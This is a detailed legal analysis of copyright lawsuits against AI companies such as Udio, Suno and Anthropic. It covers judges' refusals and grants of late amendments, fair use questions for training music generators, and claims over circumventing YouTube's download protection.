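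Suno described the request as a familiar tactic among large music companies, which file a case over a sample of works, let it run for years and then expand it near the end of discovery. Its best example was *Epidemic Sound v. Meta*, a dispute over music in videos on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2024 the judge ruled out later additions from Epidemic Sound's catalogue, because each work would require evidence of registration and ownership, and adding them would "unduly delay" the case even more. Epidemic Sound filed a second lawsuit over other works in December 2025.

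Suno also cited *After II Movie v. Grande Communications*, a film piracy case in Texas. The plaintiffs there tried to add new parties and works two years into the case, arguing that the claims came from the same facts, but the court found undue prejudice. Neither case concerned AI, but that matters little here because the burden of proving ownership is the same whether the defendant copied a work to train a model or to put it in a video.

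Suno's lawyers also argued that the labels had previously indicated they would refuse to provide full ownership evidence if the list grew. In their motion, the labels promised to produce what was "necessary" on a "reasonably expedited basis", but they gave no date, so a judge worried about delay had little reason to be reassured.

Hellerstein ruled while Saylor was still considering the motion. On July 2, three days after the New York order, Suno's lawyers sent it to Saylor and asked him to rule the same way. According to Complete Music Update, they argued that each of Hellerstein's reasons was "equally present - or more material" in their case, partly because the labels wanted to add twice as many recordings. The comparison was fair on the number of works and the stage of the case, but a New York trial judge's ruling does not bind a court in Massachusetts.

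### Saylor's two rulings

On August 18, Saylor refused to let the labels add the recordings but allowed them to add a circumvention claim based on Suno's use of software to download audio from YouTube. The Udio case already included a similar claim.

In response to the labels' complaint that refusing to add the recordings would reward copying on a huge scale, the judge in the Suno case accepted that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. But he said adding so many works would have "obvious consequences of complexity and delay". He wrote that a ruling on fair use would probably settle the main issue in the case, and that Suno was entitled to a timely one. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) quotes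 his conclusion that the added complexity and delay "will likely prejudice Suno".

Saylor's reasoning is very close to Hellerstein's. Both judges acknowledged the labels' right to sue over the other recordings but refused to add them because that would delay a decision on the central question. The passages quoted in press coverage do not mention Hellerstein, so it is unclear whether Saylor relied on his order. Saylor could easily have reached the same result without it, because Suno had made all the main arguments in its brief before Hellerstein ruled.

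The quoted passages also contain no finding that the labels were careless, although a lack of diligence would have been enough to defeat the motion in Massachusetts. Saylor seems to have said more about the amendment's effect than about who caused the delay.

The length of the delay alone does not seem to explain the judge's decisions, because on the same day he reached opposite results on the labels' requests to add the circumvention claim and the recordings, each made after about four months. Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with tools such as YT-DLP, and they asked to add the circumvention claim on September 19. They received the match results for the recordings in January 2026 and filed that motion in May.

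Two differences could explain this. The labels made the first request about nine months before fact discovery was then due to close, and the second only five weeks before. The circumvention claim also mostly concerns how YouTube's protection and Suno's software work, which the parties can investigate once for all the recordings, whereas adding 61,026 works would have required proof of ownership for each. The labels had argued that adding works under an existing theory would be less disruptive than adding a new theory, but Saylor allowed only the new theory.

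He also did roughly the opposite of Suno's fallback request. Its lawyers had asked him, if he allowed the recordings, to pause discovery on the circumvention claim while they argued that the claim failed as a matter of law.

The claim Saylor allowed also probably caused at least part of a ten-week delay. In July, Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* gave April 9, 2027 as the deadline for motions that could decide the case. On October 30, Saylor moved it to June 22 and gave the parties until November 20 to finish fact discovery on circumvention, PayAuthors reported. The delay is short compared with the time the parties would have needed to exchange contracts for tens of thousands of recordings.

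### The second lawsuit against Suno

Saylor said that the labels could file a separate lawsuit, which would probably be assigned to him, and that he could pause it until he had ruled on fair use. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026), he saw a separate lawsuit as the lesser of two unappealing options.

A paused second lawsuit would work much like the labels' proposal to add the recordings and set them aside. In both, the parties would litigate fair use on the original list and argue about ownership of the rest only if they had to. But the separate case protects Suno from a ruling that formally covers works whose ownership nobody has examined. It also keeps disputes over the new list out of the first case, where they might have come up even if the added recordings had been set aside.

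On September 18, Universal and Sony companies sued Suno over 60,202 recordings. The complaint makes the same three kinds of claim as Sony's second suit against Udio, and the court assigned the case to Saylor. The labels seem to have trimmed the list after the refusal. The May motion covered 61,026 recordings. Even if those included all 560 from the first complaint, 60,466 were new, 264 more than the September total.

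On the same day, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reported a new lawsuit in which the labels accused Suno of finding a roundabout way to train its v6 models on unlicensed music. This may be the same complaint. If so, the labels are also suing over conduct that came after the copying in the first case, which would help them answer any objection that they had split one claim in two.

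Suno has not objected to claim splitting in any reported filing. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) lists Suno's defences, including fair use, copyright misuse, innocent infringement, invalid registrations and the time limit for suing, but not claim splitting. The objection would be awkward for Suno to make because it told Saylor in June that a new lawsuit was the right way to bring these claims.

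Suno also said in its answer that it did not know who owned the 60,202 recordings. This response is routine, but it means the labels still have to prove they own every one, and the refusal to amend only delayed that work.

The time-limit defence may matter more here than in the Udio cases. Under the stricter rule, which counts three years from the copying, the September 2026 lawsuit reaches back only to September 18, 2023. Suno had launched in July of that year, so the copying behind its first public model would fall outside the limit. If Saylor had allowed the amendment, the labels could have argued that the new claims dated back to June 2024, which would have covered copying from June 2021 onwards. Udio launched later, so Sony risks much less by suing it separately.

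The labels could have avoided some of this risk by filing the second lawsuit in May 2026 instead of asking to amend. During the four months they spent on the motion, the limitations cut-off moved from before Suno's launch to after it. They can still rely on the discovery rule and on any later copying, as Sony can against Udio. But a plaintiff with older claims has good reason to file a separate case without waiting for permission to amend.

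On October 30, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case, which he had suggested he might do. Its lawyers argued that both cases involved the same claims, facts and defences, and that the first could settle whether training was fair use, whether the labels' theory of market harm was sound and whether the law covers the kind of protection YouTube uses. They said Suno was preserving the relevant data.

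This argument is hard to reconcile with what the same lawyers wrote in June, when they told Saylor that evidence about 560 recordings could not decide fair use for 60,000. In October they asked him to wait because a ruling on the 560 might settle the question for everyone. The two positions are partly compatible. A ruling that rejected the labels' theory of market harm as a matter of law would affect every recording, but a finding that AI songs had reduced sales of particular hits would not. Winning the first case would therefore help Suno more broadly than losing it would hurt.

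No ruling on the pause had surfaced by early December.

### The publishers' case against Anthropic

Music publishers including Concord and Universal's publishing company sued Anthropic in October 2023 for training its Claude models on song lyrics. Nearly two years later, on August 11, 2025, they asked to add piracy claims. According to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026), the publishers alleged that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download books of lyrics and sheet music from two pirate libraries. Because BitTorrent users normally upload pieces of a file while downloading it, the publishers also wanted to accuse Anthropic of distributing their works.

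The publishers said they learned of the downloads from Judge William Alsup's rulings in *Bartz*, the authors' case against Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025) reported that they pointed in particular to a July order, issued only a few weeks before their motion. They said one of the libraries held more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music.

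In September the publishers warned that they would bring the claims in a separate case if the judge refused. Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025) quoted their objection that splitting such closely related claims would be "contrary to any notions of judicial economy". Sony later made the same efficiency argument to Hellerstein.

Judge Eumi Lee refused the request on October 8, 2025. She gave her reasons aloud at the hearing, and her short written order does not repeat them. Suno's lawyers, who cited the transcript in their brief, say she found that the publishers had not been diligent and told them to proceed on "the complaint that they have". That summary comes from one side in another lawsuit, but the reason is plausible because the authors in *Bartz* had learned about the downloads through their own case, and the publishers had been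 suing the same company for longer.

Suno overstated the similarity, however, when it described the publishers' motion as an attempt to add works. The publishers mainly wanted to add a new account of how Anthropic had obtained the works and a new claim that it had distributed them. They also had a weaker excuse than the record companies. Sony had announced from the start that it would add recordings, and it had been negotiating access to Udio's data since the first months of the case. The publishers knew they were suing an AI company over its training data but apparently did not ask early enough where the data had come from.

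On January 28, 2026, the publishers filed the second lawsuit they had threatened. It covers more than 20,000 songs and also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a defendant. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* put the amount at stake at $3 billion. As with Sony, the refusal to let the publishers amend their first case left them free to file a much larger one.

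A California federal judge dismissed the publishers' claims in that case on November 4, 2026, but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. This suggests that the judge thought the publishers could fix the problems by alleging more facts or stating their claims differently. Amending the complaint would have done them little good if she had thought they were barred from bringing a second lawsuit at all.

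A second lawsuit gives the defendant another chance to challenge the complaint, including parts that resemble claims it has already answered in the first case. That risk is smaller for Sony because Hellerstein has already refused to dismiss the circumvention claim and Udio never asked him to dismiss the infringement claims.

### Additions that judges allowed

Plaintiffs did better in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (Northern District of California, 2025), which a handful of authors brought against the AI company MosaicML and its owner, Databricks. Like Sony, they asked to add works they had newly found in the training data. The judge allowed the amendment, even though he said their explanation "does not justify over a year of delay in this case".

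The judge's main reason was the stage of the case. Several months of discovery remained, and the authors had asked within the time allowed. He contrasted this with older cases in which plaintiffs had tried to amend after the court ruled on summary judgment. He also noted that under the law of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, delay alone is not enough to refuse permission to amend.

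*Mosaic* and the publishers' case were in the same federal district, and the plaintiffs in both had apparently been slow. The deadline is the most likely reason the results differed. A plaintiff who asks before the deadline can win despite a delay, but one who asks afterward has to show diligence. Sony resembled the *Mosaic* plaintiffs more than the publishers, because the New York schedule had ended only the period for amending without permission. Sony still lost because it asked near the end of document discovery and wanted to add so much.

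*Kadrey v. Meta* shows that a court may allow a plaintiff to add claims very late. A group of authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over the books it used to train its Llama models. As fact discovery was ending, they asked to add two claims based on internal Meta documents about its use of pirated books. One was that Meta had removed copyright notices from the books, and the other was under a California computer fraud law. Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the amendment in January 2025, although he doubted that the claims would succeed, and both later failed.

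Timing alone would have counted against the authors in *Kadrey*, but they had a more specific excuse than the publishers because they relied on documents that Meta had produced late in discovery. Their new claims also concerned books already in the case, so Chhabria did not have to add thousands of new titles, each with its own ownership records.

A ruling in the authors' litigation against OpenAI went further, because Judge Sidney Stein had already forbidden new claims. The authors still accused OpenAI of infringing by downloading pirate libraries, separately from any training, and OpenAI asked him to strike the allegations. He refused in October 2025 because the authors had already set out the underlying facts and infringement claims, although they had changed their legal theory, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

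The authors suing OpenAI could reuse facts they had already alleged, but Sony had to supply 30,000 new titles because a general allegation of mass copying does not identify the recordings a defendant has to answer for. Sony might still have hoped for similar reasoning, since Stein sits in the same court as Hellerstein. Sony too had described mass copying from its first complaint and wanted to rely on the same facts.

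The authors also had a procedural advantage over the record companies. They brought these three cases as class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many others in the same position. If a judge approves the class, the case can cover a huge number of works without the named plaintiffs having to add each one to their complaint, which is how the *Bartz* settlement came to cover some 480,000 books. Sony was suing only for itself, so it had to list every recording on which it wanted damages. Class actions largely avoid this problem, but they have others, including the need to persuade a judge that the members' claims are similar enough to try together.

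### Comparing the outcomes

The table sets the Udio order beside the other rulings.

| Case | What the plaintiffs wanted to add | Stage of the case | Reasons for the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony v. Udio | 30,442 recordings | Five weeks before document discovery was due to end | Udio's secrecy; Sony's request came over a year after the inspection terms | Refused, June 2026; second lawsuit |
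| UMG v. Suno (recordings) | 61,026 recordings | Five weeks before fact discovery was due to end | Suno's secrecy, slow negotiations and four months of checking by the labels | Refused, August 2026; second lawsuit |
| UMG v. Suno (circumvention) | One claim about YouTube downloads | About nine months before fact discovery was due to end | Labels waited about four months after Suno named its tools | Allowed, August 2026 |
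| Concord v. Anthropic | Claims about pirated songbooks | Nearly two years after the case began | Publishers' lack of diligence, by Suno's account of the hearing | Refused, October 2025; second lawsuit |
| In re Mosaic LLM | Newly found works | Several months of discovery left | Authors' unjustified delay of over a year | Allowed, 2025 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Two claims about books already in the case | Around the end of fact discovery | Authors relied on documents Meta produced late | Allowed, January 2025 |
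| OpenAI litigation | Claims about downloading pirate libraries | After an order barring new claims | Authors changed their theory but not the facts | Allowed to remain, October 2025 |

The outcomes correlate most closely with the amount of new evidence each request would have required. Both requests to add tens of thousands of recordings failed, while the successful ones involved a limited number of works or claims that the parties could investigate without examining a whole catalogue. The publishers' request fits this pattern less clearly. It would have required evidence about file-sharing and about which songs appeared in the pirated books, but Lee seems to have refused it mainly because the publishers should have acted sooner.

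Timing also mattered, though less consistently. Judges were more willing to allow additions when months of discovery remained, as in *Mosaic* and with the circumvention claim against Suno, but *Kadrey* is the exception.

Whether the plaintiffs were to blame for the delay does not reliably predict whether a judge will allow a late addition. The judge in *Mosaic* criticised the authors but still allowed their amendment. Hellerstein and Saylor refused the labels' requests, even though the defendants had kept the relevant information secret. In the passages quoted, neither judge found that the labels had been careless. A defendant's secrecy may excuse a late request, but 30,000 ownership disputes would still take just as long to resolve.

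These are only seven rulings by six judges, bound by the precedents of three appeals courts, so the pattern could easily change. The Udio and Suno refusals are also not fully independent of each other, because Sony was a plaintiff in both cases, the same law firm defended both companies, and Saylor had Hellerstein's order before he ruled. They are better evidence of how judges respond to one particular strategy than of a general rule for AI cases.

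None of these rulings shows what would have happened if Sony had asked for less. When Universal and Warner left the case, 1,337 recordings apparently left with them, and Sony could have proposed replacing those with the same number of its own. Hellerstein might still have refused so late in discovery, but Udio could not have said that the case was growing far beyond the one it had first agreed to defend.

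## What the case over 333 recordings can decide

Sony's original action covers only 333 recordings, but it raises two large legal questions. One is whether a company may copy music without permission to train a music generator. The other is whether Udio broke a separate law when it took the files from YouTube. Courts have decided questions like the first on far fewer works. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the individual plaintiffs sued over three books they had written, and the Second Circuit ruled on a project in which Google had scanned more than 20 million. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), publishers objected to photocopying by hundreds of the oil company's scientists. The two sides agreed to argue fair use over eight articles from the files of one scientist, whom they picked at random.

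Sony's 333 recordings apparently come from the labels' 2024 list, which covered fewer than 100 artists. This suggests that most of the performers are well known. Because the recordings weren't chosen at random, they may not represent the rest of Sony's catalogue on questions where hits and obscure tracks differ.

### Court rulings on AI training

Udio wrote in its first answer, in August 2024, that no US court had ever ruled against hidden copying that led to a new, non-infringing product. It can no longer say that, because on February 11, 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for the legal publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence. Ross, a startup, had trained a research tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. Lawyers typed questions into the tool and got back relevant passages from court opinions, according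 to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* describes the ruling as the first by a US court on whether AI training is fair use.

Two California rulings followed in June 2025, both on language models that generate new text. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use and compared the training to teaching schoolchildren to write. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on narrower grounds, because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence that its models hurt their sales. He expected copyright owners with better evidence to win many such cases. He stressed that his ruling affected only those 13 authors, since the case was not a class action.

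Briefly's *Training Data on Trial* finds one principle in the three decisions: courts reject training that reproduces a work's market function and allow training that uses works as data. This principle is too simple for Udio's case, because a music generator arguably does both.

The Third Circuit upheld the *Ross* decision on September 29, 2026, in the first US appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes to train a competing product, and the judges treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Madigan (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writing on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright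 owners. Authors Alliance called the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) and also objected to the holding that copyright protects the headnotes.

The Ross decision does not bind courts in New York, and Ross's tool did not generate anything new. Sony can still cite the ruling to show that training a rival product on someone else's work may not be fair use.

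No US court appears to have ruled yet on fair use for a music generator. The publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics may produce the next decision involving music. At a hearing in late October 2026, Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

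A German court has already applied US fair use law to Suno. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno accepted that it had taken the songs from YouTube and trained on them. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court rejected Suno's fair use defence and ordered it to stop copying the songs for training, including in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the judges distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because simple prompts had produced music substantially similar to the originals and Suno's service could substitute for them.

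Suno can appeal the Munich judgment, which would not bind an American court in any case. The judgment also concerned compositions, which a similar melody can infringe. Sony owns recordings, and US law lets anyone imitate how a recording sounds. The Munich court's reasoning about competition is therefore more useful to Sony than the court's findings about similarity.

### The purpose of the copying

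Udio says it used recordings as data, which its software searched for patterns such as how drum beats differ between country and hip-hop. People now use the model to make their own songs. Udio's 2024 answer mentions a man who proposed marriage with a Udio song and a musician who had lost the use of his hands. Its lawyers rely on a ruling in which the Second Circuit let Google copy whole books to build a search tool.

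Sony says Udio copied music to sell more music. It can cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of Prince to illustrate a magazine article. The Supreme Court counted this against the foundation because the photograph Warhol based the portrait on served essentially the same purpose.

The result may depend on whether the judge describes Udio's use narrowly, as copying files so that software can measure them, or broadly, as building a service that generates songs for people to hear. The narrow use is nothing like listening to a song, but the broad one is much closer to what a record company does. Google's search tool did not replace the books under either a narrow or a broad description, so the Google Books precedent helps Udio less than its lawyers suggest.

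Alsup and Chhabria both found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose, even though the models could write books. But a language model can also answer questions and write code, while Udio's model only makes music. That puts Udio closer to Ross, which built its tool to compete with Westlaw.

Udio replies that courts have allowed hidden copying even when it led to a competing product. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games, and an appeals court ruled that the copying was fair use. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Bibas distinguished such cases because the copying in them had been necessary to innovate, and he did not think Ross's copying was.

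Udio can make a better case for necessity than Ross could. Nobody owns a musical style, and a model probably can't learn one without processing many recordings. But Udio still has to explain why it needed to use Sony's recordings without a licence, when it could have paid for music or trained on a smaller collection.

Sony may also argue that taking the recordings from YouTube counts against Udio. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), the Second Circuit allowed judges to consider whether a copier obtained a work in bad faith, but did not treat bad faith as decisive. The Supreme Court later doubted in *Google v. Oracle* whether bad faith matters at all.

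Adding 30,000 recordings would not change any of this, as long as Udio collected and used them in the same way as the 333.

### The nature of the recordings and the amount copied

The second factor favours Sony because music is creative work, and it would favour Sony for the longer list too. But courts seldom give this factor much weight, and Udio could lose on it and still win the case.

Sony accuses Udio of copying entire recordings, which normally counts against a defendant under the third factor. But in the Google case the Second Circuit accepted the copying of whole books because a search tool needed the full text and readers saw only short extracts. Udio can argue that its model needed whole songs to learn how they develop, and that the public hears none of the original sounds. Udio says it released the product only after building filters to block outputs that sounded too much like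 an existing artist's voice. The labels' prompt tests suggest that the filters often failed, but imitating Springsteen's voice does not copy his recordings.

Bibas decided the second and third fair use factors in Ross's favour, because the headnotes were not very creative and Ross did not show them to the public. Ross's fair use defence still failed because of the purpose of its copying and the effect on the market, so Udio could win on the third factor and still lose.

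The third factor could become more important if Sony's experts found that Udio's model had memorised recordings and could play them back. In Munich, the judges found that Suno's models had memorised the six songs. Udio denies that its model stores any copies.

The choice of recordings could matter for memorisation. A model is more likely to memorise something that appears many times in its training data, and YouTube probably has more uploads of a hit than of an obscure album track. Proof that Udio's model had memorised "All I Want for Christmas Is You" would not show that it had memorised the other recordings. Apart from that, a longer list would not matter much, because the third factor concerns how much of each work Udio took, not how much of Sony's catalogue.

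### The effect on the market

Sony argues that competing songs from Udio could eventually flood the market, which lawyers call market dilution. Music Business Worldwide reported in May 2024 that Udio was generating ten files a second, which would be 864,000 a day. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026) acknowledges the article without confirming the rate. A large number of files is also weak evidence of harm, because many may be discarded drafts.

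Alsup rejected the dilution theory in *Bartz*, reasoning that copyright does not protect authors from competition by new works. Chhabria accepted it in principle in *Kadrey* and named songs among the things that generative AI could produce in endless quantities. The theory may suit music better than books because streaming services commonly divide a pool of money according to each recording's share of plays. A play of an AI song can therefore reduce what everyone else earns, even if the song does not resemble any particular recording.

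Udio calls this an old complaint from an industry that has always feared new technology. In its 2024 answer, Udio cites American musicians' campaigns against records in the 1930s and synthesizers in the 1960s, and a vote by a branch of the British musicians' union to ban drum machines in the 1980s. These examples don't address Sony's point, because nobody had to copy thousands of recordings to build a drum machine.

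Udio has a better argument in the exception that lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording. Congress adopted it in 1971, and Udio says the record industry wanted it because a band could otherwise be sued for playing in a familiar style. Udio can argue that if Congress chose to permit that competition, a court should not count it as harm. Sony can reply that the exception covers only the new recording, while this lawsuit is about the copies Udio made beforehand. No appeals court seems to have decided this question. Sony's reading fits the exception's wording better, but Udio's would apply the same rule to human and AI imitators.

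The choice of recordings could most easily change the answer on market harm. Chhabria thought AI-generated books were unlikely to take many sales from famous authors, whose readers want books by them in particular, but could crowd out lesser-known writers. The same may be true of music. A Mariah Carey fan will probably not settle for a soundalike, while someone who wants quiet piano music for studying might not care who recorded it. If Sony's 333 recordings are mostly hits, evidence about them could understate the harm to the other 30,000.

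How Sony chose the recordings matters more than how many there are. Suppose experts wanted to estimate what share of Sony's recordings had lost listeners to AI music. Their estimate would be within about 5.4 percentage points of the true figure with a random sample of 333 recordings, and within about 0.6 with a random sample of 30,117. The smaller sample would be accurate enough for most purposes. An estimate based on a list made up mainly of hits could be much further off, however long the list was.

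### Whether Udio's licences prove a market for training rights

Sony also says Udio deprived it of licence fees, and points to the licences Udio has since signed with other music companies. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees against Texaco because publishers already had a workable way to sell permission to photocopy. The court said such losses count only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Training licences were rare when Udio copied its first recordings, but the deals of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that a market was likely to develop.

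The obvious objection to counting lost licence fees is that it is circular, because a copyright owner always loses a fee when someone uses a work without paying, so counting that loss would defeat every fair use defence. The Second Circuit addressed this objection in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a case about concert posters in a book on the Grateful Dead. It held that an owner can't claim lost fees from a transformative use, and that a publisher's willingness to pay for a licence did not stop it from relying on fair use.

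Under the two decisions, the licence question depends heavily on the first factor. If a judge finds Udio's training transformative, the licences are largely irrelevant under *Bill Graham*; if not, the judge can count the lost fees under *Texaco*. Similarly, in the AI rulings, Alsup and Chhabria, who found training transformative, refused to count lost training fees, while Bibas, who did not, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data.

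Udio can also dispute what the deals prove. Universal and Warner licensed their music while settling lawsuits, and a company may pay to end a lawsuit it expects to win. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 generally bars a party from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. Sony has a stronger argument from the agreements with Merlin and Kobalt, which did not settle the majors' lawsuit. Even those may cover more than training, since Udio wanted music for a new service. Kobalt's deal also presumably covers songs rather than recordings.

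Experts would have to look at the same licensing deals whether Sony sued over 333 recordings or 30,117, because AI companies buy access to large catalogues. The price of licensing exactly 333 recordings would be of little use to a judge.

### The circumvention claim

Even if Udio wins on fair use, it could still lose over how it got the recordings. YouTube protects against downloading partly with a "rolling cipher", which encrypts part of each media file's web address and changes the method from time to time. YouTube's own player works out the address to play the file, while a stream-ripping program works it out to save a copy. In its April 2026 answer, Udio admitted it had acquired "some of its training data" with the program YT-DLP.

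That admission does not settle the claim, because the law treats two kinds of protection differently. It forbids bypassing an access control, which restricts who can see or hear a work. It does not forbid bypassing a copy control, which lets people see or hear the work but stops them from copying it. A person who bypasses a copy control may still infringe copyright by copying the work, but can defend the copying as fair use. Selling tools to bypass either kind of protection is illegal, but Sony does not accuse Udio of that.

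Udio says the rolling cipher is only a copy control because anyone can listen to the music on YouTube. UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.’s Motion* (2025) argues that a measure can control access without blocking it completely. According to the brief, YouTube's protection stops people from playing videos offline without a subscription, avoiding advertisements, or getting around age or country limits. The labels compare it to DVD encryption, which the Second Circuit treated as an access control in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), even though anyone who bought a disc could watch it on a licensed player.

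The comparison helps Sony, but a DVD owner needs an authorised player to watch the film at all, while YouTube gives almost anyone a working player for free. Udio would say that the cipher keeps nobody from the music. Sony would say that YouTube gives listeners access to a stream but withholds the underlying file.

In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, dated April 15, 2026, Hellerstein found Sony's allegations plausible but said the complaint lacked enough detail about how YouTube's measures work. He did not choose between these views, and Udio can raise the same argument again once both sides have presented evidence.

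The Second Circuit may decide first whether the rolling cipher counts as an access control. Yout, a stream-ripping service, had asked a federal court in Connecticut to declare its business lawful. The judge ruled in 2022 that the cipher could count as one, and Yout's appeal was still pending when Hellerstein wrote his order. An appellate ruling would bind the judges in both of Sony's cases against Udio.

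The labels say fair use cannot excuse circumvention, because Congress created specific exemptions for legitimate uses. They also point out that Udio could have avoided the circumvention claim by buying the recordings. That would have been expensive for a startup, but it would have left only the dispute over training.

The court can answer the legal question just as well with 333 recordings as with 30,000, since the cipher does not depend on the song. Sony must still prove that Udio used YT-DLP to get each recording, because Udio has admitted using it only for some of its data.

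Hellerstein ruled the same way in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a proposed class action that independent musicians brought against Udio on June 16, 2025. On May 21, 2026, he let them pursue a claim that Udio had bypassed protections on YouTube and Spotify. According to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026), he wrote that he saw "no reason to deviate from my reasoning in Sony". Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) reports that a judge in Massachusetts has also allowed independent musicians to proceed with copyright and circumvention claims against Suno.

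In May, Hellerstein dismissed two other claims by the musicians suing Udio. One accused Udio of making derivative works, meaning new versions of existing works, and he allowed the musicians to try again. The other was a Tennessee unfair competition claim, which he dismissed because federal copyright law displaced it. The musicians asked him to reconsider the Tennessee claim, saying they would have alleged that Udio extracted their voices and identities separately from the recordings. He refused on August 17 because they had raised those facts too late (Hellerstein, 2026, *Order and Opinion Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration*). He gave them 30 days to seek permission to amend their complaint, and said that training on an artist's voice might, in some circumstances, affect interests that copyright does not cover.

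Sony's case does not include a claim about imitating voices, so a ruling that Udio's copying was fair use would not stop a singer from suing over an imitation of their voice.

### How a ruling could bind the parties in the second action

A fair use ruling on 333 recordings could affect the other 30,117 through issue preclusion, which stops a party from reopening a specific question it has already lost. Claim preclusion can bar even a claim no court has examined. In the Second Circuit, issue preclusion applies only if both cases raise the identical issue, the first court actually decided it, the losing party had a full and fair chance to argue it, and the decision was necessary to a final judgment.

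If Udio loses on fair use, it could hardly argue again in the second action that its training was noncommercial or transformative. But the first court would have considered the market for only 333 recordings, so Udio could still argue that its songs did less harm to the others. If Sony loses, it could argue that its less famous recordings suffered more. The judge in the second case would have to decide whether the difference in harm was large enough to make fair use a new issue.

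The reasoning behind the first ruling would therefore matter as much as the result. As in the Suno cases, a judge who rejected the theory of market harm altogether would give Udio a defense to claims over every recording on the longer list. But if the judge found only that Sony had failed to prove lost sales for the 333, Sony could still produce better evidence.

If Udio wins the first case, the seven labels that are plaintiffs only in the second action can argue that the result does not bind them, just as they could if Udio raised claim preclusion.

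If Sony wins, the seven labels could try to use the ruling against Udio, which was a party. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), but told judges to refuse it when a new plaintiff could easily have joined the earlier case and had waited to see who won. That objection would be weak here because Sony tried to add all seven labels to the first case and Udio opposed the motion. The independent musicians in *Justice* could also try to rely on a Sony victory, so Udio risks more by losing the first case than it can gain by winning it.

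*Parklane* also allows a judge to refuse preclusion if the defendant had little reason to defend the first case vigorously. Udio could owe far more in the second action than in the first, but it can't plausibly claim it didn't know the stakes, because Sony filed the second action long before any fair use ruling in the first. If a jury found that Udio had willfully infringed the 333 recordings, Sony would probably try to use that finding in the second action too. Sony would have a good argument for copying from the same period, but it would still have to prove that it owns the other recordings.

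A summary judgment ruling on fair use may not end a case, since a jury might still have to set damages. But in *Lummus v. Commonwealth Oil Refining* (1961), the Second Circuit said a decision could be final enough for issue preclusion before the whole case was over. If Sony and Udio settled both cases after such a ruling, it would matter to other companies mainly as an example, because one trial judge's decision does not bind another. A Second Circuit decision would bind every federal trial court in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

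If the Massachusetts court in the Suno case issued a final judgment that the rolling cipher is not an access control, Udio could try to hold Sony to that result, since Sony is a plaintiff there too. Sony might answer that courts in different circuits should reach their own views on a pure question of law. But a loss for Suno would not bind Udio, because Udio is not a party to that case.

### The new judge and the evidence still to come

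Hellerstein may not decide these questions in Sony's case, since Judge Vargas was signing orders in it by December 1. No published explanation or exact date for the change has surfaced. Hellerstein was still presiding over *Justice* on August 17, 2026, when he scheduled a conference for October 16.

Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a new judge revise earlier rulings before final judgment, so Sony could in theory ask Vargas to reconsider the refusal to add recordings. But judges rarely undo a colleague's decision without new law or evidence, and Sony is already suing over those recordings in a second case. The change of judge matters more for the circumvention claim, because Hellerstein left its central question for later and Vargas may now have to answer it.

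Vargas's order of December 1 moved the deadline for the sample of Udio's logs back by four weeks, to December 18. Bot Mutiny reported that neither the order nor the parties' joint request specifies the size of the sample or whether it will include users' names. No date for the fair use motions has become public either.

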